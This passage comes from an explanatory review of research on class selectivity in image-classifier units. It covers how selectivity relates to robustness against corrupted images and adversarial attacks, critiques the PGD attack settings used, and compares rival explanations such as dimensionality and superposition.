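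In the one earlier experiment on timing, Leavitt and Morcos phased in the regularizer over five epochs. For ResNet18, that was a delay of only about 110 steps, so we can infer little from it about starting the penalty after a full ImageNet epoch. Repeating the Tiny ImageNet experiment at an alpha of −5, with all layers regularized and several starting points measured in steps, would show whether a late start also prevents the losses there.

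### Later studies of units during training

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the timing experiments or tracked the class selectivity index during training in other kinds of network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, most work still treats a trained model as static, though public collections of models saved partway through training have made it easier to study how models develop.

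Several studies of related properties also find large changes early in training. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) labelled what the neurons of a ResNet18 detected after the first, eleventh and last epochs of training on photographs of places. The features became more complex, but the neurons diverged from one another early and then mostly kept detecting similar concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that, in models trained on part of ImageNet for 400 epochs, the units' interpretability scores changed mainly in the first 100.

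*IRIS* (2026) measured selectivity for edge orientation in a large image transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The early layers were the most orientation-selective and settled very early in training, while deeper layers gradually lost this selectivity. Class selectivity in ResNet-50 changed differently, falling in the early and middle layers and staying high in the last module.

In language models, specialization can increase during training, as *TopK Language Models* (2025) found in a 24-layer model. During the first 1,000 steps, one neuron position responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but it later did so in deeper layers too. The fall in class selectivity on ImageNet is compatible with this trend, because a unit that changes from a rough detector of one class into a precise detector of wheels becomes more specialized but may score lower on the class selectivity index.

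## How does selectivity affect robustness to corrupted images and to adversarial attacks?

Networks trained to be less class-selective recognize more corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy photographs, but make more mistakes on images that an attacker has altered to fool them. Leavitt and Morcos reported both effects in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (October 2020, revised March 2021). The evidence is fairly good for corrupted images but weaker for attacks, because one of the two attacks may have changed each pixel by only about one brightness level out of 255, and the other alters the image in a single step and often misses errors that stronger attacks find.

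### The two kinds of test

Average-case robustness is accuracy on images degraded by ordinary corruptions. Leavitt and Morcos measured it with two public benchmarks. Tiny ImageNetC contains 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, and CIFAR10C contains 19. Each kind comes at five levels of severity, so they tested each network on 75 degraded versions of every Tiny ImageNetC photograph and 95 of every CIFAR10C photograph.

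Worst-case robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly using the network's own gradients. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for each pixel, as training does for each weight, then changes the pixels to raise the loss instead of lowering it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel once. It then changes every pixel by the same amount, making it brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss.

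Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recalculates the slopes after each one. If a step takes a pixel further from its original value than a fixed budget allows, the attack pulls it back to the limit. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + s × sign(∇ₓ loss))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, s is the step size, ∇ₓ loss is the set of slopes and Π pulls the pixels back within the budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 and computers usually store them in 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight levels.

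### Accuracy on corrupted images

After ordinary training, ResNet18 classified 13.5% of the corrupted images correctly, averaged over all corruptions and severities. At an alpha of −2, it classified 17% correctly, or about a quarter more images.

These low scores may be partly due to the choice of photographs, not just the corruptions. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that Tiny ImageNetC uses different photographs from Tiny ImageNet, although both come from the same 200 ImageNet classes. If the new photographs differ from the training images in ways besides the corruptions, the benchmark understates how robust the networks are. But all the networks were tested on the same photographs, so this shouldn't bias the comparison between them.

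Lowering selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy on all 15 corruptions and ResNet50's on 14 of 15. ResNet20 improved on 14 of 19, which is less convincing. If each corruption were an independent coin toss, 14 or more gains would happen about 3% of the time, but the corruptions aren't independent, because a network that handles one kind of blur well tends to handle others well.

The workshop paper, first released in July 2020, gives slightly more favourable figures. It reports a gain of "as much as 4%" on Tiny ImageNetC and an improvement for ResNet20 on every corruption. It doesn't include ResNet50.

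Raising selectivity did less harm than the later paper's abstract might suggest. ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images stayed roughly stable up to an alpha of about 1 and then declined, while ResNet20's fell more steeply. So the harm was clear mainly at settings that also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

### Is this just better accuracy overall?

Lowering selectivity also made ResNet18 more accurate on clean images, by over two percentage points at the best setting, so some gain on corrupted images would be expected anyway. The benefit remained when Leavitt and Morcos accounted for this by dividing each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones.

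A rough check using the published figures suggests that higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement on corrupted images. The ordinary network's ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is 13.5 / 51.6, or 26%. At an alpha of −2, clean accuracy was between 51.6% and 53.6%, which gives a ratio of 32% or 33%. If accuracy on corrupted images had only risen in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have reached about 14%, not 17%. The ResNet20 results support the same conclusion, since its clean accuracy didn't improve at all.

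Results for individual corruptions are less uniform by this measure. The workshop paper reports improved ratios for 12 of 15 corruptions in ResNet18 and 15 of 19 in ResNet20.

The ratio is misleading for networks with poor clean accuracy. Suppose a corruption destroys all the information in the CIFAR-10 images, so that every network can only guess and scores 10%. Ordinary ResNet20, which has 91% clean accuracy, would have a ratio of 11%. At an alpha of 5, where clean accuracy is about 30%, the ratio would be 33%, and a network that also guessed on clean images would have a ratio of 100%. An apparent recovery in the ratio at large positive alphas is therefore a floor effect, because clean accuracy has fallen towards chance and accuracy on corrupted images can't fall much below chance.

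These results don't establish that class preferences in particular make a network fragile. Many regularizers and kinds of data augmentation improve accuracy on corrupted images, and the control with random class labels suggested earlier is missing here too. But the effect is probably more than a side effect of better overall accuracy, because it is larger than the gain on clean images and appears in three networks, including one with no gain on clean images.

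### Under attack, the order reverses

On images altered by FGSM or PGD, the networks with higher selectivity did better. They started with lower accuracy on clean images but lost it more slowly as the attack became stronger, so under strong enough attacks they overtook the low-selectivity networks. Leavitt and Morcos found this in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. (One sentence of the later paper states the relationship backwards, but its figure captions and conclusions agree on the direction.)

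Accuracy under attack can make a bad network seem more robust than a good one, for a reason similar to the floor effect above. A network that always outputs "cat" gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and no attack can lower that, while a good network without any defence can fall to 0% because the attacker steers it to a wrong answer every time. The comparison is therefore most informative at small positive alphas, where the networks still classify well, and least informative for ResNet20 at an alpha of 5.

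High-selectivity networks might also only seem robust because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients are a poor guide to the changes that would fool it. An attack that follows those gradients fails even though such changes exist. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with a transfer attack, which doesn't use the gradients of the network under test. They made attacked images using networks trained without the regularizer, then showed them to the regularized networks. When the changes to the images were large, high-selectivity networks again did better than low-selectivity ones. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that gradient masking doesn't fully explain the difference.

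This evidence is useful, but it has another possible explanation. Transfer attacks tend to work best between similar networks. If a strong positive alpha makes a network less like an ordinary one than a negative alpha does, images designed to fool an ordinary network would be less effective against it, whether or not it is more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends making the images with a substitute as similar as possible to the network under test. Here, that could be another network trained with the same alpha from a different random seed.

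Leavitt and Morcos also tried ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. Selectivity made no clear difference, possibly because hard photographs are a different problem from both corruptions and attacks. The result may also be another floor effect. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50 trained on full-size images, so networks trained on 64-by-64-pixel images have little accuracy to lose.

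### How strong was the PGD attack?

Leavitt and Morcos give a PGD step size of 0.0001 and a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. With steps this small, the attack may never have come close to using this generous budget. The following calculation is not a published result. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that every step pushes a pixel in the same direction, so the figures are the largest changes possible.

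| Number of steps | Largest change to a pixel | In brightness levels (of 255) | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0025 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 16% |
| 314 | 0.031 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 628 | 0.063 | 16.0 | 100% |

The 40 steps come from the paper's analysis of dimensionality, for which the workshop paper used 25. The text doesn't state how many steps the accuracy tests used. If they used about 40, the attack changed each pixel by at most one brightness level, and the budget of 16/255 had no effect because reaching it would take more than 600 steps.

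The scale of the pixel values is also uncertain. Training code for these networks often subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.23 for typical photographs. If the attack used these rescaled values, 40 steps would change a pixel by only a quarter of a brightness level, and saving the attacked image as an ordinary image file would erase the change.

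Attack steps are usually far larger than 0.0001. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared steps of a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget. For a budget of 16/255, the first two would be 63 and 157 times as large as 0.0001. Durgule's tests use 20 steps of a quarter of the budget, start from a random point and keep the worst result of three runs for each image. Covering the same total distance would take more than 3,000 steps of 0.0001.

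A small step is reasonable for comparing networks without adversarial training, which are so easy to fool that a first step of 4/255 might bring them all close to zero accuracy. Very small steps show which network fails first. The PGD results may therefore be sound evidence that high-selectivity networks are less sensitive to tiny worst-case changes, but they are much weaker evidence about changes of 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10 according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing.

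FGSM partly fills this gap, because it makes its whole change in one step and Leavitt and Morcos varied the size of that change, so it could move pixels far enough. But it calculates the slopes only at the original image and never corrects its direction, even though the slopes may be wrong further away. The other attack did correct its direction, but it may hardly have moved the pixels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers never to use FGSM as their only attack, since its inventors meant it to illustrate the linearity of neural networks, not to measure robustness.

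### What stronger attacks would add

A weak attack overstates the robustness of every network. That would change the comparison only if it overstated the robustness of high-selectivity networks more.

Selectivity could plausibly affect robustness to small and large attacks differently. Highly selective units respond little or not at all to most classes, so their ReLUs may output zero at many positions in the image. Where a ReLU outputs zero, the gradients contain no information about what would happen if the unit became active. An attack with tiny steps therefore misses these units' potential effect, but a larger change might activate them and alter the network's answer. It is unknown whether this happened in these networks.

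Another case shows how much an attack's settings can matter. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence built from several ResNet-20 networks, which had a reported accuracy of 48% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. All the attacks used a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%.

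By 2026, the usual test was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that researchers wouldn't have to choose the settings themselves. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. Each of its four attacks would help with a different weakness in the selectivity experiments:

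- One version of PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls, so a badly chosen step size can't hold it back.
- A second version replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs. When a network is very confident, the slopes of the cross-entropy can shrink to zero, and ordinary PGD then stops working.
- The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the network wrong. This suits networks without adversarial training, because it can rank them even if all of them fail at 8/255.
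- The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't block it.

Croce and Hein applied the set of attacks to more than 50 published models. Using a version that needs slightly more computation, they obtained lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. For 13 models, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds that eight of those drops were larger than 30 points. Most of these models were presented as robust, so their designers may have tuned them, knowingly or not, to resist weak attacks. Leavitt and Morcos weren't designing a defence, so they are less likely to have overfitted in this way.

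AutoAttack dates from the same year as the selectivity experiments, so it isn't surprising that they didn't use it. Running it on the saved networks would need no new training. The most informative test would compare accuracy under attack among networks with similar clean accuracy, at budgets from well below 1/255 up to the point where every network fails. If high-selectivity networks stayed ahead throughout, the original finding would be much more secure, but if they led only below about 1/255, it would apply only to very small changes to the image.

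### Does training for robustness change selectivity?

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. They trained networks with two established methods for improving robustness, without the selectivity regularizer, and measured the resulting selectivity.

AugMix improves average-case robustness by mixing several randomly altered copies of each training image and rewarding the network for giving similar predictions for different mixtures. (The paper once calls it a method for worst-case robustness, apparently by mistake.) AugMix lowered mean class selectivity in both ResNet18 and ResNet20, by about as much as an alpha of −0.1 or −0.2.

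PGD training improves worst-case robustness by attacking the training images and teaching the network to classify them correctly. It also raised class selectivity, and stronger attacks during training raised it more. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. Lowering selectivity makes networks more robust to corruption, and making networks more robust to corruption lowers selectivity. For attacks, they conclude that raising selectivity makes networks more robust, and making networks more robust raises selectivity.

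The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because AugMix changes both the training images and the loss, and either change could affect robustness and selectivity separately. For example, training on many altered copies of each image might encourage units to respond to general shapes, which are common to more classes, even if those units contributed nothing to robustness. So although AugMix lowers selectivity, the gain in robustness may not be the reason. The evidence would be more convincing if several unrelated methods of improving robustness to corruption all lowered selectivity, in proportion to how much they improved robustness.

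An experimenter could also combine the methods by training with AugMix and adding a small positive alpha to keep selectivity at its ordinary level. If most of the robustness remained, lower selectivity couldn't be the main reason AugMix improves it. They could run the same test with PGD training and a negative alpha.

The PGD training also used the same step of 0.0001, so unless it took hundreds of steps, the networks trained on barely altered images. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses changes of up to 8/255, which may affect selectivity differently.

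Adversarial training also produced dead units, and stronger attacks produced more of them. Dead units lower the average index, so Leavitt and Morcos also calculated selectivity without them and found a clearer upward trend. But leaving them out can raise the average by itself. If four units have indices of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean is 0.3. If the first two die and are left out, the mean rises to 0.5, although neither of the others has become more selective. Comparing each layer's surviving units with the same units in a network trained from the same seed without attacks would give some idea of how much of the trend this explains.

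### Later work

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated any of these robustness tests. Ranadive and colleagues restate the results in their 2023 study of early training but don't rerun the tests, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* doesn't rerun them either.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports a related result that seems to favour specialized features. It trains a classifier on top of a fixed network that had learned features without labels, using training labels of which 90% are noisy. The classifier was best at recognizing classes for which it relied on features that responded mainly to images of one class. The two findings are compatible, because the noise was in the training labels rather than the test images, and a classifier with few reliable labels may well benefit from features that already match the classes.

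## Why would selectivity trade one kind of robustness against the other?

Leavitt and Morcos propose that networks with low class selectivity have a "larger attack surface". The outputs of these networks change more in response to tiny changes in the image, their units respond to more images, and the responses spread over more independent directions. The measurements largely support these claims, but they don't establish that the extra directions cause the weakness. The proposal also does little to explain why the same networks are more robust to blur and noise.

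### How far a small change moves the output

The input-output Jacobian is a table of slopes, with one row for each class score and one column for each pixel value. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet it has 200 rows and 12,288 columns, because each image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours. If the slope of the cat score for some pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the cat score by about 0.03. For a small change to the whole image,

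change in scores ≈ J × change in pixels

where J is the Jacobian. Leavitt and Morcos summarized J by its ℓ2 norm, a single number that is large when small changes can move the scores a long way. The norm fell as selectivity rose in ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet20. This fits the results under attack, where high-selectivity networks lost accuracy more slowly.

However, the norm depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the Jacobian but leaves every prediction unchanged, and a network that always outputs "cat" with the same score has a Jacobian of zero. Networks with strong positive alphas classify poorly and may produce smaller scores, which would shrink the norm without making the networks harder to fool.

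A fairer measure would divide the gap between the two highest scores by the slope of that gap. If the gap is 2 and the slope is 4, the image is about 0.5 away from a mistake. Doubling the scores makes the gap 4 and the slope 8, so the distance stays at 0.5.

### How consistently units react

The Jacobian describes the network as a whole. To examine individual units, Leavitt and Morcos calculated the input-unit gradient, which is the slope of one unit's activation with respect to each pixel value. Its norm measures how much a small change to the image can change that unit's activation. They then divided the standard deviation of these norms by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV).

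Suppose the norms for one unit are 5, 4, 4 and 3 on four images. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the CV is 0.18, so an attacker can move this unit on any of the images. Another unit has norms of 6, 1, 1 and 0. Its mean is 2 and its CV is 1.17, because an attacker can move it easily on only one image. The CV across units uses each unit's mean, so for a layer with just these two units, with means of 4 and 2, it is 0.33.

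Both kinds of CV were higher in high-selectivity networks for both ResNet18 and ResNet20, although the pattern across units was less consistent in ResNet18's later layers. Unit activations were also easier to change, on average, in low-selectivity networks. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that an attacker can use more of the units in a low-selectivity network.

Part of this result follows from the ReLU's zero slope when a unit is silent. A unit that is silent on most images therefore has a variable gradient almost automatically. If a unit is active on a fraction f of images and its gradient is the same size whenever it is active, the CV of its gradient size is √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.5 for a unit active on 80% of images and 3 for a unit active on 10%.

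A shift before the ReLU could also lower selectivity while making the gradients more consistent. In the earlier bell-curve example, the ReLU passed the signal for about half of the images of other classes before the shift and for nearly all of them afterwards. The unit would still detect the same thing, but its output would be easier to change and would respond more consistently across images.

### Counting the directions a layer uses

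Leavitt and Morcos measured representational dimensionality with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted combination of units that varies most across images, then the combination at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. They defined dimensionality as the number of these combinations needed to cover 95% of the variance, divided by the largest number possible.

Suppose the components of a four-unit layer account for 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the variance. The first two cover 90% and the first three cover 98%, so the layer needs three of its four components and has a dimensionality of 0.75. It would need two components with a threshold of 90% and all four with 99%. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the analysis at both thresholds.

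Less selective networks had higher-dimensional representations throughout ResNet20 and in ResNet18 up to layer 9, about halfway through. Leavitt and Morcos reasoned that this would happen if concentrating class information in single units makes a representation simpler.

But selective units don't have to produce a low-dimensional layer. If 64 units each responded equally strongly to a different one of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, the layer would need 61 of its 64 components. The eight on-off units mentioned earlier have low selectivity and at most eight dimensions. Something besides selectivity must therefore contribute to the low dimensionality of the high-selectivity networks. Many units might prefer the same classes, or a few units with large activations might account for most of the variance. Dead units could contribute in ResNet20, because they add no variance but still count towards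 the total.

PCA also overestimates the dimensionality of curved data. It needs two components to describe points along a spiral drawn on paper, although the distance along the spiral is enough to locate each point. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimensionality, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. For evenly spread points in d dimensions, the median ratio is 2^(1/d). This is 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimensionality.

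The results were qualitatively similar to those from PCA. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, caution that this estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. It is therefore more useful for ranking networks than for counting dimensions.

### What changes when an image is perturbed

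Leavitt and Morcos next measured the dimensionality of the change that a perturbation causes in a layer's activations. They recorded the activations for clean images and for the same images after corruption or attack, subtracted the second matrix from the first, and applied PCA to the difference. They did this for every type and severity of corruption and for a 40-step PGD attack. Because Tiny ImageNetC uses its own photographs, they had to get the uncorrupted originals from its creators to match the pairs.

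Both corruptions and attacks caused higher-dimensional changes in activations in low-selectivity networks than in more selective ones. The changes from corruption had a higher dimensionality than the clean activations, and this increase was larger in low-selectivity networks. In early layers, attacks raised dimensionality much more than corruptions did.

Leavitt and Morcos interpret a low component count as a change to few units and a high count as a change to many, but PCA doesn't quite measure how many units change. If an attack changed all 64 units of a layer in fixed proportions, the difference matrix would have only one dimension. The component count also doesn't reflect the size of the change, since dividing every difference by 1,000 would leave it the same.

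The contrast between attacks and corruptions may also have a simpler cause. An attack calculates a separate pattern for each image, while many corruptions change every image in much the same way. For example, adding the same brightness to every image shifts the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs by nearly the same amount each time, and PCA subtracts any constant change. A useful control would add a different random pattern to each image, changing each pixel by as much as the attack does. If random patterns raised dimensionality equally, the increase would have little to do with fooling the network.

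Leavitt and Morcos think the larger increase probably reflects changes aimed at directions that the network uses to classify, but they didn't measure which directions those were. They had also suggested that a perturbation might cause a low-dimensional change if altering a few neurons were enough to change the decision. So a low-dimensional change could have fit the idea of a targeted attack as well as a high-dimensional one does.

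Another reason for caution is that large changes inside a network don't necessarily mean more mistakes. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) studied a different geometric measure in 48 small networks they trained on MNIST, 45 of them against attacks. The networks that lost the least accuracy to the kind of attack they had trained on were the ones whose activations moved furthest under attack. Unequal tests explain part of this result, because that kind of attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM at the same nominal budget.

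### Does the attack surface explain both halves?

The attack-surface account is a reasonable explanation of adversarial weakness. If many units respond to every image, and in many independent ways, an attacker has more chances to find a combination that changes the answer.

But Leavitt and Morcos manipulated only selectivity. Dimensionality, gradient variability and clean accuracy changed along with it, and perhaps the shifts before the ReLUs did too. Each of these changes may have affected robustness or may have been only a side effect.

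This account explains the corruption results less well. If every pixel changes independently and at random by a small amount, the average squared change in the scores is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes in the Jacobian. Low-selectivity networks have larger slopes, so they should handle noise worse, but they handled it better. Leavitt and Morcos note that these networks are robust to corruption even though their units' activations are easier to change on average. The Jacobian may be a poor guide here because it describes the effect of tiny changes, and most of the benchmark's corruptions are large.

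Their paper suggests that spreading class information over more units might dilute the effect of a perturbation, which is the start of a better explanation. Suppose a network judges whether an image shows a cat by averaging 50 units, and noise gives each unit an independent error of about 1. The errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.14 in the average. But an attacker who can push all 50 units by 1 in the same direction shifts the average by 1. A network with only one cat unit has an error of about 1 in both cases.

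Spreading information across units would then help against noise and make no difference to attacks, so the larger Jacobian would still be needed to explain why attacks do more damage. The argument also requires the errors to be independent, but a blur may well shift many units in the same direction. Correlating the errors of different units in the difference matrices would show how much cancellation to expect.

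### Changing dimensionality alone

To test whether dimensionality is responsible, an experimenter would have to change it while holding selectivity fixed. The component count is unsuitable for a training penalty because it moves in whole steps. The participation ratio, which Salvatore and colleagues use, is smooth:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one component. For the four-unit layer above, it is 100² / (60² + 30² + 8² + 2²), or about 2.2.

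To test whether dimensionality makes low-selectivity networks vulnerable to attacks, an experiment could compare two groups of networks with similar clean accuracy. The first would have low selectivity but ordinary early-layer dimensionality. The second would have ordinary selectivity but the higher early-layer dimensionality usually found in low-selectivity networks. If dimensionality is the cause, the first group should withstand attacks about as well as ordinary networks, and the second should be about as fragile as low-selectivity ones. Lowering dimensionality without controlling selectivity would also show whether low-dimensional representations make units more selective, which Leavitt and Morcos leave open.

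The closest existing experiment suggests the opposite. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 400 hidden units on MNIST and pushed its weight matrices closer to low-rank, meaning that they act mainly along a few directions. To do this, they penalized the sum of the matrices' singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. They also rescaled the weights at each step to keep their overall size constant. The stronger the penalty, the lower the accuracy under attack.

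This happens because, when the sum of squared weights is fixed, shrinking some singular values makes others grow. For example, singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum of squares as 2, 0, 0 and 0, but a matrix with the second set doubles any change along its one remaining direction, which an attacker can target. As the penalty grew, attacks aligned more with the dominant directions and disturbed the hidden layer more.

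Barsbey and colleagues also found that low-rank networks were less robust on CIFAR-10, for fully connected networks and ResNet18. Concentrating the weights in fewer neurons had a similar effect, including in vision transformers. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the disadvantage.

These experiments changed the rank of weights, not the dimensionality of activations, and did not hold class selectivity fixed. Still, the more fragile networks had higher dimensionality in the selectivity experiments and lower rank in these, and in both they were more sensitive to small changes. Sensitivity is therefore a better candidate for the cause of fragility than the number of directions.

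Leavitt and Morcos had good reason from earlier research to suspect that dimensionality was involved in the trade-off. They cite studies from 2017 to 2020 in which adversarial training lowered the rank of weights and representations, and in which enforcing low rank improved robustness to attacks. Other studies from that period found similar benefits from sparse weights or activations. By 2025, Barsbey and colleagues could list results both for and against such benefits. The results may conflict partly because penalizing the sum of singular values to lower rank also shrinks the weights as a whole, which makes a network less sensitive. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) calls the relationship between rank and robustness context-dependent and associates higher effective rank with robustness to injected noise.

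Recent work by Salvatore and colleagues measured a different kind of dimensionality, that of the set of all images a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robustness rose, to about 250 for the most robust network. Natural images of a class had about 10.

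This correlation doesn't extend to activations. A network that ignored most pixel directions could have low-dimensional activations and still accept a very high-dimensional set of images, because the images could vary freely along the ignored directions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that attacks become easier as images gain dimensions, but does not establish whether geometry or network architecture is responsible.

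### Superposition as a rival explanation

A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has units. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature also changes the values read out for others.

Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for each of 50 other features. An ordinary photograph fully activates only one or two of those features, which shifts the cat reading by 0.1 or 0.2. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 shifts it by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5. Superposition can therefore do little harm on ordinary images and still leave a network vulnerable to attack.

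Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 units. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and dipped when the networks stored them in opposite pairs.

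The researchers had no way to change superposition in a full-sized network, so they used sparse autoencoders to examine ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated about 126 of these directions on average, while an image altered by a PGD attack activated about 351. This resembles the finding that attacks spread changes over many dimensions, but here the increase was largest near the output, not in early layers.

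Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by setting the width of a layer. Their toy network had to pick the class with the most evidence. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength. With the width fixed, adding classes steadily lowered accuracy under attack. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weakness, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

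They then narrowed the layer before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With two units for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted which other class scores an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. These correlations don't measure how often attacks succeed, and the two-unit network had a clean accuracy of only 59%, compared with 89% for the ten-unit network.

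In another experiment, they kept the layer at its full width of 384 and increased weight decay. The number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Leavitt and Morcos used the same measure, but in the selectivity experiments fewer components went with greater robustness, whereas here they went with stronger signs of interference.

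The two findings could both be right if what matters is the number of features per dimension. A network with 80 features in 40 dimensions has more dimensions than one with 30 features in 30, but it is also more crowded. Leavitt and Morcos measured the dimensions but not the features, so we don't know whether lowering selectivity increases crowding. Selectivity can fall without more crowding, as it did when the rotation in the earlier example hid the cat detector but left the underlying directions at right angles.

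The effects of adversarial training are also mixed. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, and it had less superposition because it had fewer features to store. But the experiment's design largely determined this result. At the highest sparsity tested, the attack budget is about 1 by a rough calculation, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could erase it completely.

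*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. It measured how evenly activity spreads over the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and from this estimated how many units a layer would need to carry its features without interference. On two-class tasks, this number rose to as much as twice its usual value. On ten-class tasks it tended to fall, by up to 60%, though wide networks could still gain features. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. The losses fit the idea that spreading information widely in early layers is risky, but the gains in deep layers are hard to explain if superposition is a general cause of weakness.

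Testing wider layers could help separate the two explanations. If low-selectivity networks are fragile because their features are crowded, doubling the units per layer should narrow the gap between them and high-selectivity networks under attack. If they are fragile because an attacker has more units and directions to exploit, the gap should stay the same or grow. But width also adds capacity, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed capacity can improve robustness without hurting task performance.

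## Do other ways of making units more or less specialised give the same answer?

Other training methods have made units more specialised with little or no loss of accuracy, which the selectivity regularizer never did. However, some act on only one layer, and most change something other than class selectivity, such as how often a unit fires or how many features it represents. Several results that seem to contradict Leavitt and Morcos therefore concern a different property of the units.

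### Assigning filters to classes with a gate

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the last convolutional layer more class-specific with a learned table called a class-specific gate. The table has a row for each class and a column for each filter (unit). An entry of 1 lets the filter's output through for images of that class, and 0 blocks it.

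For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, one epoch in three used the gate:

1. The network takes the row for the image's correct class and multiplies each filter's output by its entry in that row.
2. It classifies the image from what is left.
3. The optimizer adjusts the weights and the table to reduce the cross-entropy, plus a penalty if the table's entries add up to more than a set limit.
4. Each column is rescaled so that its largest entry is 1, which gives every filter at least one class.

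The other epochs, and all tests, leave the gate out.

The gated epochs are easy because the gate reveals the label. If it lets only the six "plane" filters through, the image must show a plane, so the output layer learns to treat those filters as evidence for planes. In ordinary epochs every filter gets through, and a plane filter that responds to a cat pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Training can correct this by making the filter respond only to planes, which is probably how alternating the two kinds of epoch makes filters class-specific.

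On CIFAR-10, each class typically had about six of the 64 filters to itself, and the classes shared the other four. Liang and colleagues measured how much each filter's activation revealed about its best class. The average rose from 0.11 to 0.16, out of a maximum of about 0.33 for ten equally sized classes. Removing the plane filters left the gated network unable to recognize planes, while an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of filters most active for planes.

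| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after gated training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet152, six animal classes from PASCAL VOC | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% |

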